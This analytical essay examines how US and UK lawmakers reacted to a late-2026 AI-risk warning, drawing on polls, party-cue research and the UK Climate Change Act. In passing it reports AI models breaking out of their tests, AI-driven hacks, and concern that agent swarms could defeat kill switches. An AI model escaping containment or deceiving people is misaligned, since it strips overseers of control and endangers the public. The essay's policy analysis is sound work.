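Progress was slower in the United States. According to lgonza, one full-time staff member and a recent addition briefed 18 members of Congress and the aides of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban. Eighteen members is about 3 percent of Congress, so personal briefings can't account for the dozens who spoke up in September 2026. The aides may matter more, because an aide who had already heard the argument could help a member respond within hours.

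## September 2026 in the US Congress

When Coxon posted his warning, a small group in Congress had been talking about advanced AI for a year or more, while most other members had said little about it. Lawmakers who already had a bill to promote needed only an occasion to speak, but those who had never raised the subject may have been following colleagues.

### What members had said before

The broadest survey of members' earlier statements on AI is an amateur project. For a few hundred dollars, its creator had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, search the web for what every member had said publicly. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could equal human reasoning. It also scored how much they feared for humanity's survival and how far they saw AI as a race with China.

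Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, roughly 4 percent, seemed to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those cared mainly about beating China to it. Awareness of AGI didn't follow party lines. The members most worried about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats, but there were too few of them to conclude much about the parties.

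The creator found few errors in the quotations but called the scores noisy, and some of the judgements look generous. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri made the list of 20 for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, but many people who have never thought about AGI say the same. The method also can't distinguish a worried member who kept quiet from one who had never heard of the subject. The list's main advantage is that the creator drew it up before anyone knew who would speak in September 2026.

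Thirty-five House members had already written jointly to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on May 13, 2026, about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. (Axios reported 32 signatories, but the letter has 35 names.) The members mostly asked for help finding and repairing such flaws (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They also wanted a way to detect sudden advances in hacking, weapons research and AI research, and a plan in case a model is stolen.

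Nineteen of the 35 signers were Republicans, so members of both parties signed a warning about the most advanced AI. They warned about what hackers or China might do with it, but didn't mention extinction or AI systems acting against their makers' wishes.

The attack on Hugging Face in July made that second danger harder to ignore. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to President Trump whose signatories said they could not have asked for "a clearer warning shot". Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation. On August 4, five Democratic senators, including Mark Kelly of Arizona, criticised the administration's case-by-case handling of new models, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026).

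House Democrats were also preparing for a possible majority. Lieu and Representative Bill Foster of Illinois met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee on AI. The meeting took place in the week before Coxon's post, according to Hindustan Times.

Reporters had also said before September that lawmakers were waking up to AI risk. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes an earlier House hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii told a witness that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats.

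### Sixteen days in September

Coxon posted on Tuesday, September 8, while members were away from Washington. On Wednesday, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut replied that the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. Cruz said on television that this was "scary stuff".

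The same day, Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a new federal regulator, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, separately sent Altman questions. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risk.

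OpenAI also lobbied Congress, emailing congressional offices that Wednesday to urge members to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote in a blog post that "the AI policy window is open, for now" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

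By Friday, September 11, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. On Saturday, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours. This kept the subject in the news until members returned to Washington on Monday. That day, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI for every senator, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

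Two joint letters followed. In one, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems, as Solender (2026) reported on September 15 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the other letter, which was dated September 15 and released the next day. In it, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes the letter's closing warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot".

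On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

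The ban extends to certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the pause would not cover all AI. But existing models can deceive people in some circumstances, so the pause's scope would depend heavily on how the department interpreted the list.

### Old bills and new acts

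Most of the bills that members promoted that month were from earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced theirs. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had also introduced their bill, which would require a "kill switch" for shutting AI systems down. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing from the day of Coxon's post, lists the kill switch bill as a response to hacks by AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were promoting the FRONTIER Act, which dates from June.

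Klobuchar was also working on a bill with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. Thune had told Reuters in July that it would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with any chance of passing before 2027.

Sanders was probably also planning a ban before Coxon's post. The day after the post, he cited a poll in favour of a ban, and International Business Times reported that he had been working on AI legislation. On September 10, he wrote that he and Casar would introduce their bill soon.

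The new acts included Luna's request, Khanna's plan, Schumer's demand, the Beyer letter and Hawley's investigation. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, also founded an Innovators Caucus, mainly for small AI businesses. The caucus planned to work on a federal framework for regulating AI. Of the new acts, only Hawley's investigation used a formal power of Congress.

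The same pattern appears among the members who spoke publicly. The reports by Solender, Gold, Hindustan Times, International Business Times, The Indian Express and Mint cover 17 members who made public statements or proposals between September 9 and 11. At least 11 of them had an earlier record on advanced AI, because they were on the survey's list, had signed the May or August letter, or were working on a bill.

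The other six were Luna, Van Hollen, Morelle, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Representatives Johnny Olszewski of Maryland and Greg Landsman of Ohio. Some of them may have spoken about AI risk on occasions not in these records. But reporters tend to quote members who have a bill to discuss, so newcomers were probably more common among the dozens than among these 17.

### What stopped the bills

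House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a quick response. On September 13, he told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He wanted members to meet AI executives instead. In late 2025, Johnson had already refused to reconvene a bipartisan task force on AI, and Democrats formed their own panel, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

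Trump went further, saying on September 10 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. On September 14, he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and in another post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He could veto any bill, and Republicans who publicly disagreed with him took a risk eight weeks before an election.

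The House also had only four days left before a six-week recess, and Johnson cancelled votes on the last one. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes, supporters of two AI safety bills tried to fast-track them, but Republican senators blocked the attempts, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Even leaders willing to act would have had to choose between very different remedies, because supporters of action agreed on little beyond the need for it. Landsman nonetheless told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with the national debt. Sanders wanted to stop the development of advanced AI, while Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined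 to endorse their ban.

Coxon didn't support the most popular proposals either. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13, he suggested letting the leading companies regulate themselves while Congress worked on a long-term framework. He thought a kill switch would probably work on many current systems but might soon fail against a swarm of AI agents that had spread across the internet.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI executives that included internal and external safety audits. In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Federal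 Trade Commission also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. None of these actions created a binding safety rule, but they suggest that the administration took the political problem more seriously than Trump's posts implied.

### Reactions in the United Kingdom

British politicians also responded on September 9. Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI testing institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also make the country safer. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence in a letter to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

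Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence can't have been a response to Coxon. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Sobel introduced the bill on September 8, the day of Coxon's post, and that ControlAI had been looking for a sponsor since at least June.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on October 13 to answer questions about compulsory testing and the reporting of serious incidents. The hearing was partly a response to recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote that these warnings had shown that British policy was not yet fit for the future, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

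By October 9, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Many were probably among the 93 who had signed ControlAI's statement by May. That statement didn't mention a ban, so they had gone further than the original campaign asked.

On November 30, Burnham said controlling AI would be Britain's main goal when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but he stopped short of a ban. He hopes G20 members will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A prime minister can put a subject on the government's agenda without waiting for a committee chair. In the United States, Trump and Johnson were best placed to do the same, but both opposed new rules.

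### What the midterm elections showed

Johnson lost control of the House agenda in the November 3 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Jeffries, who had promised in September that AI would be a priority, was set to become Speaker in January.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. That conclusion goes too far for policy on catastrophic risk, because the poll combined AI with data centers, and voters may see the two very differently.

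*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, presents the same result as one about data centers alone, with 23 percent calling them crucial and 33 percent a major factor. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher with voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centers mattered to over half of voters but were not the most crucial issue. In The Argument's June poll, which let voters name only two issues, 6 percent named AI.

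Voters were much clearer about data centers. They sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Their reasons were mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed a data center in their community. When asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and fear of extinction could account for only part of that.

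In the survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't prove that the issue changed votes, since people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centers because he promoted them. But candidates could reasonably conclude that criticising the AI industry was politically safe. For lawmakers worried about catastrophic risk, that may be the most useful result of the election, even if few voters were thinking about extinction.

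### Committees and bills by December

After the election, Democrats had to decide who would handle AI. Jeffries had not ruled out a select committee in October, but in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea.

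More than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries about the choice of ordinary committee chairs. They asked for chairs who would support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from the industry's political committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

Members who didn't want to wait for a decision launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members had joined by December 1. It plans to help write bills and to inform Congress quickly after AI incidents. Its chairs are Moran and two Democrats, Beyer and George Whitesides of California, all of whom had signed the May letter. Unlike a committee, a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor.

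The table shows the main bills. Several details come from *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November 18 review by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Sponsors | Main provision | Before September 8 | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Introduced | Not passed |
| Lieu and Moran | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government could order it in a catastrophe | Introduced | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
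| Obernolte and Trahan | Independent audits, incident reports and emergency powers to suspend a model | Introduced | Trahan is rewriting it, without Obernolte's agreement so far |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Testing for catastrophic risks, especially nuclear and biological ones | In preparation | No published text by September 14 |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Probably in preparation | Introduced, not passed |

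All unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These changes might win over Democrats who found the original too weak, but the bill could lose its Republican co-author.

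Even with a Democratic majority and every Democrat in support, a bill would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. Yet lawmakers had still not agreed on the core of a bill, whether it should override state laws, or a new Senate committee, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pittsburgh television station WPXI. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states were passing their own laws.

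Interest in AI also spread to subjects that had little to do with Coxon's warning. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members were promising. The latest entries concern Nvidia's chip sales to China, Google's plans for AI in schools and the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance technology. These investigations will compete with catastrophic risk for the same committees' time.

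### How much was a cascade

Earlier organising explains much of what Congress proposed in September. Campaigners and staff had spent the summer on letters and drafts, and ControlAI had been sharing a draft ban with congressional offices for months. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

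Even if he had coordinated with campaigners, that wouldn't explain the lawmakers' behaviour. A recruitment drive should produce people who make the same request, but members asked for a special session, a new regulator, talks with China, kill switches and several kinds of committee. Organising had given some of them a bill to promote, but it doesn't explain why so many spoke in the same three days.

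The timing is better explained by members reacting to the same news. Their statements came within a day of the post, and most of the members in the news reports were already interested in the subject. Cruz said he had read the whole thread, and Murphy replied to it directly. Trahan mentioned both the resignations and the AI models that had broken out of their tests. Hawley, Blumenthal and the signatories of the Beyer letter relied mainly on the breakouts, which they could have cited weeks earlier. They seem to have used Coxon's post as an occasion to press a case they had already made.

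Shared incentives may have strengthened the reaction. The election was eight weeks away and the AI industry was unpopular, so a Democrat could gain from criticising it whether or not any colleague had. Republicans had more to lose because their president supported the industry. This fits the party balance of the reaction, which was very different from the May letter's.

A cascade probably accounts for some of the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 members spoke and 14 of them were newcomers, about the same share as among the 17 in the news reports. If colleagues prompted all the newcomers and nobody else, each statement led to an average of 14 ÷ 40, or 0.35, further statements, which is too few to keep a chain going for long. The true figure could be lower, because some newcomers were surely reacting to the news, or higher, because members with an earlier record may have waited to see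 whether others spoke.

None of the 17 credited a colleague in the remarks reporters quoted, but politicians rarely do. The Beyer letter is more likely to show colleagues' influence, since somebody had to ask for each signature. Five of its ten signatories had also signed the May letter. Some of the other five may have signed because they trusted Beyer or another experienced member, as cue-taking would predict.

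Researchers could improve on these guesses with public data, because the identification number of every post on X encodes the time of posting. According to the numbers in Solender's links, Luna posted her request at 7:00 a.m. Eastern time on September 9, Moran responded at 12:46 p.m., and Sanders posted about his bill at 11:59 a.m. the next day. With posting times for every member, researchers could check whether members tended to post soon after colleagues with whom they often cosponsor bills.

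## Party cues and the case for a cross-party coalition

People who know little about an issue often follow party cues, which are signals from party leaders about which side the party is on. These cues reach far more people than the cues lawmakers take from trusted colleagues. Voters also notice cues from the other party's leaders and may take the opposite position.

This danger is an argument for recruiting backers of AI risk laws from both parties early, as ControlAI did among British lawmakers. The first people to speak about a new issue determine which party the public associates with it, and when one party comes to own the issue, the other party's supporters turn against it. But a law needs votes from both sides, or at least has to survive a change of government.

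### Early movers in parallel worlds

Researchers can't easily test in real politics whether early speakers decide which party takes which side, because they can't rerun history. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, avoided this problem by copying the music experiment in which the same songs competed in separate worlds. They asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to agree or disagree with 20 statements on subjects that might one day become controversial, such as robot lawyers and licences for jurors. They had pretested the statements to find ones on which the parties had little existing opinion.

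Macy and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to ten worlds of about 227 people each. In two worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the parties were level. Each answer updated the colour for the next person.

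The colours changed individual answers only moderately. People sided with the earlier members of their party 62 percent of the time when they could see the colours and 51 percent of the time when they couldn't. But if 62 percent of Democrats lean one way and 62 percent of Republicans lean the other, the parties end up 24 points apart. Macy and colleagues measured similar gaps of 29 points among people who identified strongly with a party and 21 points among the rest. Without the colours, the gaps were about 10 and 8 points.

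The side each party took on a statement was close to random. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in at least one world and Republicans were in at least one other. In one world, for instance, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while in four others the positions were reversed. Across all pairs of worlds with colours, the parties had swapped sides 49 percent of the time.

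The first ten people to answer had a lot to do with it. The party gap among them had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later, so it accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. The gap in the worlds without colours, which reflects how much a statement naturally appeals to each party, had a correlation of only 0.18 and accounted for about 3 percent. (Elsewhere the paper gives that correlation as 0.43, which would raise the share to 18 percent.)

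In a second experiment, 2,310 people first had to choose an explanation for their party's position and then predict, for a chance to win $100, which party would agree more. The first ten answers now accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation and natural appeal for about 48 percent. Macy and colleagues think the additional tasks shifted attention from the colours to the content of the statements. Early speakers may therefore matter less on an issue that people have had reason to think about.

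The experiments also left out party leaders, news coverage and conversation, all of which would probably strengthen party loyalty. But the colours showed which party was ahead and not by how much, so a tiny early lead looked the same as a large one. Macy and colleagues chose this design to stop early leads from wearing away.

This is good evidence that chance can decide which party takes which side on a subject nobody has thought about. By September 2026, AI risk was no longer such a subject. Most of the members of Congress who spoke about it that month were Democrats, and President Trump, whose cue matters most to Republicans, had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

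The first lawmakers to speak about AI risk can easily come mostly from one party by chance. If there are ten of them, and each is equally likely to come from either party, seven or more will belong to the same party about 34 percent of the time. Campaigners who want a balanced start therefore can't just rely on whoever volunteers.

### The backlash over climate change

Climate change is the usual American example of an issue that became identified with one party. Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that much of this change was a reaction to Democratic leaders, though many accounts blame the companies and think tanks that spread doubt.

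Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into two measures of scepticism, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one yearly from 1986 to 2014. They used software to measure possible causes in news coverage, including cues from each party's politicians. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially those from Democrats. To check whether the cues could cause such a change, they also ran an experiment that showed party cues to some of 3,000 Americans recruited online.

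The historical evidence is only suggestive. It covers just 56 quarters over fourteen years, during which the country also went through a deep recession and a fight in Congress over a bill to limit emissions. An experiment can show that a cue changes someone's answer a few minutes later, but the effect of real cues over years is hard to separate from the effects of other news.

Party cues influence some beliefs more than others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, yet had no influence on their doubts about evolution. People presumably get their beliefs about evolution from church and family, long before they hear a politician discuss it. Few people grew up with teachings about superintelligence, so opinion on AI risk is probably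 more like opinion on climate change.

The two studies point to somewhat different strategies. If conservatives mostly follow their own side's leaders, as Tesler's account suggests, a few respected Republicans who take AI risk seriously could do a lot to spread concern among them. If conservatives mostly react against Democrats, as Merkley and Stecula argue, those Republicans may not be enough while Democrats dominate news coverage of AI risk. A campaign would then also have to persuade some of its most enthusiastic Democratic supporters to leave the public advocacy to others, which most would probably be reluctant to do.

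The proposed remedy can also affect whether people believe a warning. In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported an experiment in which Americans read a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a possible policy. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said when the policy was regulation or a tax on emissions, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation. People who dislike a solution seem to doubt the problem, so if warnings about AI always come with a proposal for a new federal department, they may fail to persuade Republicans, whoever delivers them.

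### How partisan AI risk is

In the autumn of 2026, Americans disagreed about AI risk much less than the parties' leaders did. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 adults that Politico commissioned. The survey ran from September 13 to 15, the week after Coxon's post, and grouped respondents by their 2024 presidential vote. The AP-NORC poll published on October 8 grouped its own by party.

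| Question | Harris voters or Democrats | Trump voters or Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (September) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate risk of it (September) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Pause AI development (September) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (October) | About three-quarters | About half | Roughly 25 |

In the September survey, the two sides agreed more about the danger than about a pause, but slightly more Trump voters wanted a pause (44 percent) than wanted development to continue unabated (40 percent). If the sample included about 800 Trump voters, that lead is too small to distinguish from a tie, but the 14-point gap between the two groups of voters is too large to be chance.

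Competition with China seems to explain part of the gap over a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping America's lead over other countries. Similarly, in the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans cared more about competing with China and Democrats cared more about the environment, according to Daily Sabah. A Republican who fears losing control of AI may therefore still reject any pause that doesn't bind China.

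These differences are modest by American standards. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called climate change a major threat, a gap of 55 points. The questions aren't the same, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

For the same reason, readers shouldn't treat the AI polls of the past year as a trend. In Politico's poll from April 2026, 44 percent said that AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). The AP-NORC figure in October was 64 percent. The two pollsters put differently worded questions to different samples, so the 20-point difference doesn't show that public opinion changed.

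Wording can matter even more than that. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. In Politico's September poll, only 48 percent of adults favoured a pause. Many people like the idea of careful development but don't want development to stop.

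Pollsters have to repeat the same question to find out whether voters are dividing by party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, by party, how about 1,300 adults answered the same questions in February and March and again in June and July. Both rounds came before Coxon's resignation. A third round with the same questions could show whether Republicans became less worried after Democrats took up the issue and Trump dismissed it, as the theory of backlash predicts.

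Voters did not clearly favor either party on AI at the start of the year. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, before most of the year's alarming events (The Washington Times, 2026). Asked which party handled AI better, 20 percent chose the Republicans, 19 percent the Democrats and 33 percent neither, while 24 percent thought they were about the same (The Greek Courier, 2026). In October's AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better equipped to handle it.

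So a cross-party campaign was still possible that autumn, at least among voters. But voters who distrust both parties don't necessarily want them to cooperate, and a candidate who wanted to claim the issue for one side could also benefit from that distrust.

### What the other party's support is worth in Congress

In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) asked whether members of Congress get more done when they attract support from the other party. One theory predicts that they do, because committee chairs prefer to spend time on bills with broad appeal. The opposite is also plausible, because leaders who want to draw a sharp contrast with their opponents may favour bills that only their own party likes. Dennis Hastert, a former Republican Speaker, would bring a bill to the floor only if most of his own party supported it.

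The study covers every member of both chambers from 1973 to 2016. For each two-year Congress, it records the average share of a member's cosponsors who came from the other party. It compares this share with a score, averaging 1, that rises as the member's bills advance from introduction towards becoming law. To avoid just comparing moderates with partisans, the researchers compared each member's results across different Congresses, and adjusted for seniority, committee posts and several other advantages.

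When the other party's share of a member's cosponsors rose by about 19 percentage points, the member's score rose by 0.08 in the House and 0.06 in the Senate, or 6 to 8 percent of the average. The benefit did not shrink as the parties grew further apart, and it held for both majority and minority members.

The gain from adding cosponsors from the other party was also largest for members who started with hardly any. The score peaked when about half the cosponsors came from each party, then fell. A House member would score an estimated 0.45 points higher with an even split than with cosponsors from only one party. The difference would be about 0.56 points for members of the majority and only 0.14 for the minority. House Democrats would therefore seem to have the most to gain from finding Republican cosponsors after January 2027.

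Other advantages raised a House member's score more than an even split of cosponsors did. Belonging to the majority party added 0.79 points, and chairing a committee added 2.76, about six times as much as an even split.

The results don't prove that cosponsors from the other party cause bills to succeed. Members of both parties may cosponsor a bill because it is already likely to pass or because it is uncontroversial, although the pattern remained when Harbridge-Yong and colleagues left out commemorative bills. The study also measures lawmakers' overall records, so a campaigner can't use it to estimate how much one more Republican cosponsor would help a particular AI bill.

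Its most practical finding is that members who cosponsored more of the other party's bills attracted more cosponsors from that party to their own. A Democrat who wants Republican cosponsors for a bill on AI audits might start by cosponsoring a Republican's bill on another subject.

### The UK Climate Change Act

Campaigners for cross-party coalitions often point to Britain, which dealt with climate change very differently from the United States. In April 2005, the MPs Michael Meacher (Labour), John Gummer (Conservative) and Norman Baker (Liberal Democrat) presented a climate bill that the environmental group Friends of the Earth had helped to draft. The group then ran the Big Ask, the campaign that is compared with ControlAI. It asked MPs to support the idea by signing an early day motion, a short statement that almost never leads to a debate.

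In the end, 412 of the 646 MPs signed. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, who wanted to change his party's image, called for a climate law in 2006, and the Labour government announced a bill that November. In October 2008, the House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. The Act set a binding emissions target for 2050, required the government to accept a limit for each five-year period until then, and created an independent committee to advise on the limits.

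Labour had a majority and could have passed the Act alone, but cross-party support made the government move sooner than it had planned, since ministers didn't want to look less green than the Conservatives. It also protected the law after Labour lost power in 2010. Conservative prime ministers kept it for 14 years, and in 2019 Theresa May strengthened its target to net zero emissions.

The protection wasn't permanent, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act if her party returned to government. Even so, 17 years of agreement between the main parties is a long time for a law that affects energy, transport and housing.

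A comparable attempt in the United States failed. In June 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, with only eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. The contrast fits the case for a coalition, but the countries also differ in other ways. A British government with a majority controls the parliamentary timetable and does not need the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate. The Act is also one success picked from a great many early day motions, most of which achieved nothing.

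### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

On AI itself, the clearest show of agreement between the parties came on July 1, 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. The House version, which passed in May by a single vote, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill when she voted for it.

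Opposition grew quickly over the next few weeks. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state has a large music industry, worried about its effect on laws protecting children and artists. She negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, its main defender in the Senate, then withdrew her support and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against her amendment.

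The result overstates how much the senators agreed. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, so its supporters had no reason to cast an awkward vote for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

It is also far easier to build a coalition against a proposal than for one. Some senators cared about child safety, others about musicians, consumer protection or states' rights, and hardly any of the argument was about extinction. They could all vote no for their own reasons, but to pass a law they would have had to agree on a text. The vote is strong evidence that both parties will resist an attempt to prevent AI regulation, at least regulation by the states, but weak evidence that they could write a federal rule together.

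### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

A week after Coxon's post, the Pro-Human Assembly tried to build a coalition around a positive goal. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom on September 15. The main speakers were Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and one of the best-known figures on the nationalist right. Axios had reported that Coxon would join them. Curi (2026) wrote in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that AI was scrambling traditional alliances.

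Sanders and Bannon were both angry at AI executives, but they proposed different approaches to China. Sanders complained that the public had almost no say in what profit-seeking executives were building, and Bannon called the executives arrogant and untrustworthy. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and to send home Chinese nationals working in American laboratories.

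Doing both would be difficult. A treaty to pause AI would require each country to check what the other was doing, which probably means inspectors, shared technical standards and scientists who know each other. Someone who thinks China would cheat might well prefer Bannon's plan, while someone who thinks an arms race is the main danger would think the plan makes matters worse. More meetings won't settle that disagreement, because it depends on what each side believes about China.

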